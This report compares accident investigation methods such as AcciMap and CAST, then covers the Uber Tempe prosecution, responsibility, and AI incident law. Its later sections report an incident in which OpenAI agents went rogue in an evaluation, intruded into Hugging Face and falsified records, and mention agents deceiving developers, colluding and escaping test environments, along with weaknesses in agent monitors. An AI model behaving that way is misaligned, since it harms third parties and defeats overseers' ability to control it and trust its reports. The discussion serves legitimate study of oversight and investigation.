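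The clearest contrast between methods comes from a study of a crash in Bangladesh. In December 2014, a passenger train hit a van at a level crossing in a container depot, killing six people. The van driver had seen the train and sped up, ignoring a guard's hand signal. In *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, Hamim, Hasanat-E-Rabbi and colleagues (2022) analysed the crash with AcciMap, CAST and the perceptual cycle model, a psychological account of how expectations guide what people notice and do. The AcciMap and CAST analyses led to recommendations at every level up to an international railway association, while the psychological analysis led only to recommendations about the people and equipment at the crossing.

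This supports the claim that a method affects which levels an investigation reaches, but the choice of methods largely determined the result, because the psychological model is designed to study individuals. Hamim and colleagues also knew the case well, since two had interviewed the witnesses and another had directed the institute that investigated the crash. Their stated aim was "to demonstrate the utility of a mixed-method approach". In most such comparisons, the researchers likewise choose the methods, know what each should reveal and then judge the results themselves.

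A systemic method may also be more than an incident needs. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* classed nuclear plants as systems that are hard to describe fully and whose parts depend closely on one another. Such systems call for methods such as STAMP. But the study found that most incidents the industry investigates are simpler and better suited to other methods.

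### Whether analysts agree

If two analysts use the same method on the same accident and reach different results, a long list of organisational factors may reflect the analyst more than the accident. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examined this with the Tempe crash. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed the crash with AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then repeated the analysis four weeks later.

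The researchers supplied the contributing factors, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST. With AcciMap, participants placed each factor on one of eight levels and drew links between factors. With CAST, they received a finished control structure, matched each factor to one of its 14 lines of control or feedback, and classified the failure. To compare analysts with one another, the researchers used ten of the more experienced participants. The table gives the share of choices in one analysis that also appeared in the other.

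| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Two different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place factors on levels | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap: link factors | 36% | 27% |
| CAST: match factors to lines of control or feedback | 66% | 61% |
| CAST: classify the failure | 43% | 56% |

The researchers had set 80 percent as acceptable, and no task reached it. Analysts were fairly consistent in placing factors on levels, given that random guessing among eight levels would produce agreement of about 13 percent. They were much less consistent in drawing the links, which carry the causal argument of an AcciMap, and reproduced only about a third of their own after a month. Readers can therefore trust the factors in a published AcciMap more than the links between them.

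To compare the methods overall, the researchers combined four counts into one figure, the Matthews correlation coefficient. Hits (H) are choices that appear in both analyses, misses (M) and false alarms (F) are choices that appear in only one of them, and correct rejections (C) are options that neither analyst chose:

(H × C − F × M) ÷ √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

When analysts repeated their own work, CAST, AcciNet and AcciMap all scored just under 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Between different analysts, CAST scored 0.49, AcciNet 0.34 and AcciMap 0.31.

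CAST's advantage may be partly due to the design of the test. CAST users worked with fewer factors and chose from a fixed scheme, while AcciMap users could link any of 37 factors to any other. The researchers also say that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures, as real investigators must.

The result for AcciNet shows why such tests are needed. *The Accident Network (AcciNet)* introduced the method with an analysis of the same crash and claimed that this analysis showed it went beyond existing methods. In the reliability test, AcciNet did no better than CAST on any overall measure, and analysts using it agreed with each other about as little as those using AcciMap. AcciNet's developers had planned this testing from the start.

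Researchers can also measure agreement when analysts have to find the causes themselves. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four separate analyses of the Sewol ferry accident in South Korea. The two that used STAMP shared 65 percent of their causes, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38 percent. The overlap between the two methods was only 8 percent.

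The gap between 65 and 38 percent is the best evidence that the choice of method changes what analysts list, because different teams agreed far more when they used the same method. Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, since a STAMP analyst might write "missing feedback" where an AcciMap analyst records a manager's decision. With only two studies for each method, it could also reflect the particular teams. Filho and colleagues call the overlap between methods "validity", but agreement between two analyses doesn't show that either is correct.

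*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises a healthcare test in which three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams identified factors in people's actions and work processes more consistently than they identified organisational factors, which systemic methods are supposed to bring out.

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis. Results from AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet all matched the expert analysis moderately well, which Hulme and colleagues judged unsatisfactory. The study measured how closely practitioners agreed with experts, whose own judgement could have been mistaken.

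Better training might help analysts agree. The 30 participants in the Tempe reliability test had about six hours of training. Only eight rated their knowledge of AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for CAST. *The big picture on accident causation* (2020), a review of AcciMap studies, also recommends teaching analysts more about systems thinking. The Tempe results don't show how well experienced teams would agree.

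The Tempe test also does not settle the claim about organisational factors, because participants received the factors instead of finding them themselves. A direct test would randomly assign investigators to different methods, give them all the same interviews, logs and company files, and have people who did not know which method each investigator used count the organisational factors each one found. None of the comparisons described here did this.

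### What the first investigators wrote down

Most researchers who use AcciMap or CAST work from someone else's investigation report, so whichever method they use, they cannot identify management decisions that nobody recorded.

Woolley and colleagues applied AcciMap to 100 reports from five Australian construction companies, all on serious injuries or incidents that could have caused them. According to Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*, the reports concentrated on human error and decision-making. They did so even though the companies had used ICAM, an investigation method with its own category for organisational factors.

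Porter and colleagues also summarise a Brazilian study that found a similar pattern. Four analysts applied HFACS to government reports on machinery accidents and found unsafe acts in 90.5 percent of cases and unsafe supervision in 87.1 percent, but organisational influences in only 56 percent. Organisations may have contributed less often than supervisors did, but it is at least as likely that inspectors who visit a factory after an injury write more about the machine and the supervisor than about organisational factors such as the budget.

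Stanton's AcciMap of the Tempe crash has the same limitation, because he drew it before the NTSB published its evidence about Uber's management. The NTSB investigators' access to Uber's staff and records mattered more than any diagram for finding organisational factors in the crash.

The model can still matter if investigators choose it early enough to guide what they collect. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and Lundberg and colleagues argue that the causes an investigator finds will reflect those assumptions. An investigator whose manual has headings for equipment and human error will look for evidence to put under both. The argument is plausible, but the study did not test what investigators found when they used the manuals.

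CAST at least shows where the record has gaps. In a benchmarking exercise by the Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's science service, one team tried several methods and noted that its CAST analysis had identified several dozen unanswered questions about why the accident happened. The team was lukewarm about AcciMap, calling it "not 100 % negative but not 100 % positive" and wondering whether it was a method or only a framework.

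Organisations can also improve the original record. Researchers designed a near-miss reporting form based on systems thinking. *Evaluation of construct and criterion-referenced validity* compared completed forms with interviews and found that they matched closely. A company that runs AI agents could adapt the form to ask staff who report an incident about workload, deadlines and earlier warnings, as well as the agent's commands. The form would still depend on staff being willing to write down what they know about their managers.

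### Whether the recommendations get stronger

In the Bangladesh study, CAST led to 36 recommendations, AcciMap to 24 and the psychological model to 10. Many came from more than one method, so Hamim and colleagues list 44 distinct recommendations. Of these, 19 came from both AcciMap and CAST.

The list of recommendations is less favourable to CAST than the totals are. Of the 17 recommendations that only CAST produced, 14 concern feedback, and most of these are for organisations to share information or coordinate better. Some nearly repeat each other. For example, one is for planning bodies to receive information about illegal vehicle modifications, and another is for higher authorities to receive it. But at least one of the 17 is a strong remedy, a sensor to alert train drivers when a vehicle is on the crossing.

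All three methods, including the non-systemic psychological one, led to the most obvious physical repairs: barriers across the road, working signals, a road divider, and a see-through wall to replace the solid one that had blocked both drivers' view. The two systemic methods, AcciMap and CAST, also both led to weak recommendations to train van drivers and to fine passengers who ride on the outside of trains. They mainly added recommendations at the higher levels, such as assessing traffic risks before approving a depot beside a railway. Such assessments could prevent many other crashes, but only if an authority enforces them.

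Two other comparisons favour STAMP, the theory behind CAST. In the Sewol studies, Filho and colleagues found that STAMP led to a wider range of recommendations across the system levels, while AcciMap tended to produce recommendations about the system as a whole. Porter and colleagues describe a study of a 2012 pipe rupture at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, which the official investigation had analysed with AcciMap. Researchers who applied STAMP to the same accident judged it more useful for generating recommendations, partly because it captured flaws in controllers' process models. However, they had the advantage of starting after the official investigators had finished.

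None of these studies scored the recommendations by strength. Hospital researchers have done this for root cause analysis, but not for AcciMap or CAST. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) examined the 1,137 recommendations in 227 analyses of serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. On a scale much like the ranking of corrective actions used for the fourth question, 8 percent of the recommendations were strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. In 72 percent of the analyses, no recommendation was strong.

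Kellogg and colleagues (2017) found a similar preference for instruction at a large American teaching hospital. Their study, *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, covered 302 analyses over eight years, and training was the most common remedy, at 20 percent.

These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but they don't show that a systemic method would provide it. Hospital teams may choose training because they can arrange it themselves, whereas redesigning an infusion pump requires its manufacturer. A new method does not give a hospital power over its suppliers. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found evidence for this kind of explanation when they interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for a second study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at causes they already had a remedy for. Rasmussen had described the same stop rule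 decades earlier.

Researchers could use NHS England's move from root cause analysis to SEIPS to test whether the method changes what investigators find. They could take reports from before and after the change, remove anything that identifies the method, and have independent raters score the recommendations. They would have to account for hospitals now choosing which incidents to investigate in depth.

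### Whether later accidents become rarer

A recommendation can prevent accidents only if someone carries it out and it works. Stanton's experts rated the evidence of practical impact as medium for both AcciMap and CAST, and as high for the bow-tie, an older diagram with a hazard's causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the barriers between them. These ratings are opinions about usefulness, not counts of accidents prevented.

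British railways have the most striking before-and-after record. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) lists four train accidents between October 2000 and November 2004 that killed 28 people in total. RAIB began work in October 2005, and in the almost 13 years between then and the paper, no main-line train accident killed more than one person. The run ended in August 2020, when a derailment at Carmont in Scotland killed three.

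Such a long gap is very unlikely to be luck, but RAIB does not deserve all the credit. By the end of 2003 the network had fitted equipment that automatically brakes trains passing certain red signals, and Network Rail had begun to take track maintenance back from contractors. The record also can't separate the effect of RAIB's method from the effect of having an independent investigation body with legal powers. If RAIB did help, its authority and access to evidence may have mattered more than how its staff arranged the causes.

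Engineering X's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk* attributes a significant fall in train accident risk between April 2014 and March 2019 to a Network Rail programme. Network Rail analysed how and why its equipment could fail, compared a wide range of remedies, and paid for those that would reduce risk most within its budget. The programme is closer to a test of systems thinking because the analysis led directly to spending decisions. But the improvement could have come from the spending or the ranking of remedies, and neither depends on AcciMap or CAST.

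The hospital evidence is less encouraging. Kellogg and colleagues found that several types of serious event kept happening over the eight years they studied, despite repeated analyses. They could not tell whether these events had become rarer because they did not know how many patients were at risk.

For automated vehicles and AI agents, the question is even harder to answer, because there are few severe accidents and companies change many things at once. Uber changed its cars' braking, its staffing, its driver monitoring and its test route before it resumed testing after the Tempe crash. If its cars had then driven for years without a death, nobody could have said which change was responsible, or whether an AcciMap or a CAST analysis would have led Uber to make the changes sooner.

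## Responsibility, the law and access to evidence

Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whom to charge over the crash in Tempe, and they charged only the operator. They did not have to work out which changes would prevent a similar crash.

### One prosecution

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes in Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. The prosecutor there, Polk (2019), wrote that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County. She also doubted that the crash video accurately showed what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

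Polk cleared Uber about eight months before the NTSB published its evidence on the unwatched video, the missing safety plan and the switch to lone operators. Prosecutors did not charge the company afterwards either.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, an Associated Press story published by LAist, reports that the conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

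The prosecutor told the judge that the operator "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer, who asked for six months of unsupervised probation, replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

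Under Arizona law, endangerment requires recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. Negligent homicide requires only a gross failure to notice such a risk, but the prosecution must also prove that the failure caused a death. The plea therefore let both sides avoid a trial over whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. Because the plea was negotiated, it is weak evidence of what a jury would have decided.

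### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which public attention centred on the operators and pilots.

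The outcome in Tempe matches this pattern closely, since Arizona convicted only the operator in the car. The part about control fits less well. The operator had no influence over the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the staffing, but she had a brake pedal and an unobstructed view, and the rules prohibited her from using a phone.

The idea may better fit people who oversee AI agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents now work so fast, and in such volume, that people often cannot supervise them in detail. He also said that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). An employee who formally approves the actions of several hundred agents would then be responsible for all of those actions while having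 real control over very few.

### If everyone contributed, who is responsible?

Critics can object that systemic analysis, though it may seem to correct this unfairness, creates a different one. If 19 actors contributed to a death, each can blame the other 18, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture", but a culture can't be prosecuted. When a company investigates itself, a promise to keep the review "blameless" can protect a candid engineer but also keep senior managers' decisions out of the report. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't give the name or job title of whoever let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

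One reply is that causing harm is not always an offence. An AcciMap records only causes, whereas a court also asks whether the person had a duty, could have foreseen the harm, and acted carelessly or worse. Volvo's agreement to let Uber switch off its braking system was a cause of Herzberg's death, but it may have been a reasonable decision by a supplier that expected Uber to provide its own safeguards. The legal bar on using NTSB reports in suits for damages relies on the same distinction between cause and offence. News coverage can blur this distinction, as when LAist's story on the plea cites the NTSB's finding against the operator.

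Just-culture rules in European aviation offer another reply, because they leave gross negligence and wilful violations punishable. The Uber operator knew the phone rule and broke it, so such a rule might not have protected her. But the European regulation (376/2014) covers "front-line operators or other persons", so an investigator should apply the same test to managers. Green reports in *Death By Uber 1*, drawing on reporting in Wired, that some people in Uber's self-driving division feared lone operators would become bored and distracted, and proposed random checks of the in-car video. A few days before the crash, at least one supervisor urged the company to bring back the second person after finding that cars with one occupant often returned damaged.

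If that account is right, somebody at Uber received a specific warning about the safeguard that failed. They may have recklessly ignored it or still been considering it, depending on who received it and when. Polk's letter does not mention the warning. Just culture does not settle who decides whether an act was an honest mistake or gross negligence, and an employer that decides this after its own accident has an interest in the outcome.

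The third reply is that investigators can trace responsibility through people's roles. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) distinguish four senses of responsibility: role (what a person's job requires them to look after), moral, legal and causal. They argue that when an autonomous system has no operator, its safety engineers become more directly responsible for how it behaves in use. After analysing the Tempe accident report, they concluded that existing safety practice may not identify all role responsibilities in a way that supports an analysis of causes. They connect this to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, which could record who is responsible for each decision the argument depends on.

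The NTSB's evidence shows how much such a record would have helped.

| Decision at Uber | What the NTSB's evidence establishes | What a record of roles would add |
|---|---|---|
| Delay emergency braking by one second | Uber feared false alarms and relied on the operator | Who accepted that reliance, and who had to show that an operator could react in time |
| Put one person in each car | An operational decision that let Uber run more cars | Who assessed the effect on attention |
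| Review video mainly after complaints | Supervisors rarely looked | Whose job it was to check how often operators looked away |
| Test without a safety plan | The head of operations, with no background in safety management, was responsible for safety | Who decided that this was enough |

The last row also shows a limit of the approach. If the company never created a role, nobody can have failed in it, so the investigator has to ask who should have created it.

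Courts can also make a company pay without finding a guilty individual. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents, and that he compares such a rule to the law on faulty products. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his version for non-lawyers, "if you break it, you pay for it". Such a rule would deal with the problem of many hands, because a company could not escape liability by showing that many of its employees had each contributed a little. It would also give the company a reason to keep fewer written records. A country that adopts the rule therefore has a greater need for investigators who can demand records and whose conclusions lawyers cannot use in the damages case.

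### Who can demand the evidence

The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation and writes no regulations, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI describe its powers in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The agency can issue subpoenas, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. It still needs technical help from the companies it investigates. In the Tempe investigation, few people outside Uber could have explained why the software discarded an object's history, but the NTSB chose its own questions and published findings that embarrassed the company.

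A company that reviews itself can fix problems faster, as Uber did with the braking delay, but it also decides how much to investigate.

No American agency has comparable powers and expertise for AI. Arnold and Llerena wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face intrusion had done so with OpenAI's consent. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, whose narrow scope left the organisational causes unexamined. OpenAI said it had invited the researchers in, which is to its credit, since it could have refused. The short visit also weakened the evidence. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to help read the transcripts, and Wijk told reporters that this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning.

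Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigative agency modelled on the NTSB. It would investigate only when a defined trigger occurred, examine only that incident and protect certain confidential information. Those limits might make companies more willing to accept it. But if the legislation defined "the incident" as only the break-in, investigators could struggle to examine decisions about training and monitoring made in the months before.

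Congress has also tried to obtain evidence from OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes a letter that Senator Hawley sent to the company on 9 September, with answers due by 1 October. He complained that the outside investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), his 16 questions include why OpenAI continued testing after it had seen evidence of rogue activity, which the company's own report did not explain. Mother Jones doubted that OpenAI would comply. The company had already missed a House deadline for its incident logs, and a week later it supplied only some of them.

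Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to testify at Hawley's hearing, which ended without agreement on what to do next. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

Lawsuits may produce more documents than letters do. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It seeks no damages, only a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general sued in November. If either case reaches discovery, lawyers could ask for the staff messages from late June. But they would look for proof of a violation, and a settlement could keep the messages private.

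OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, including to staff and training. Anthropic's first choice is the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay for the work and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has significant other business with a laboratory should hold such a post. They have a point, because an evaluator with a large contract to lose has a reason to stop investigating once it finds a cause the client can accept. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company could end it.

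### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Before sending anyone to OpenAI, METR set out what a proper investigation would need in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which its *Updates* page lists under 28 July 2026. METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. In May, it had documented 44 such incidents across four companies.

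The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions such investigations would address. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with those causes.

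To answer these questions, METR asks for permission to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough investigations, it adds ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR estimates that a full investigation would take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations to establish basic facts sooner. The visit to OpenAI in the following weeks lasted six days and, if Hawley's letter is right, did not include use of the main model.

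METR focuses on an agent's "motives", meaning the tendencies that made it act as it did, and how training and deployment produced them. This suits METR's expertise, and no inquiry can recommend a change to training without such evidence. The focus also acts as a stop rule, which determines where the search for causes ends. An investigator who finds that a training run rewarded cheating has found a root cause in METR's sense, while someone using CAST would go on to ask who approved that run and why. METR's request for staff interviews leaves room for these further questions, but none of the questions that The Decoder lists requires an investigator to ask them.

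METR's later work with OpenAI has also been technical. According to the Updates page, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in October testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What the law requires after a serious incident

European Union law comes closest to requiring an investigation. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities, then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act does not define root cause analysis. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so these duties have little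 effect yet.

Article 55 separately covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, such as the most capable chatbots. Their providers must document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. It calls for a root cause analysis, which should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards.

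*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the European rules with the main American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident".

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Analysis of causes | Organisational causes |
|---|---|---|---|
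| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Investigation required, method left open | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Root cause analysis centred on the model's outputs | Not mentioned |
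| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required | Not required |

An incident report in California only has to give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that state laws largely require companies to write a safety plan and follow it.

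It is unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion counts as a critical safety incident under California law. The categories for stolen model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. That leaves the category for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, and the evaluation was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk increased enough.

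European law has a similar gap. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that caused most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told reporters that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". He overlooked the state laws, but he may well have been right about this incident.

Near misses mostly fall outside these duties. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened. Under such a definition, a company need not report ten escapes from a test environment if all were harmless, even though the pattern would be very useful to know about.

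Incident forms can lead people to focus their reports on the overseer. The European Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposes a more detailed form whose categories of cause include overreliance and human error, but someone with a deadline could tick "human error" without explaining how the incident happened.

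Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of the organisation as well as the model: changes to the design after release, the assumptions behind risk decisions, who had oversight, and how staff approved or escalated problems. Such records could show who decided on 27 June that OpenAI's evaluation did not need to stop, and what they had been told. None of the rules in the table lists these records as part of an incident report.
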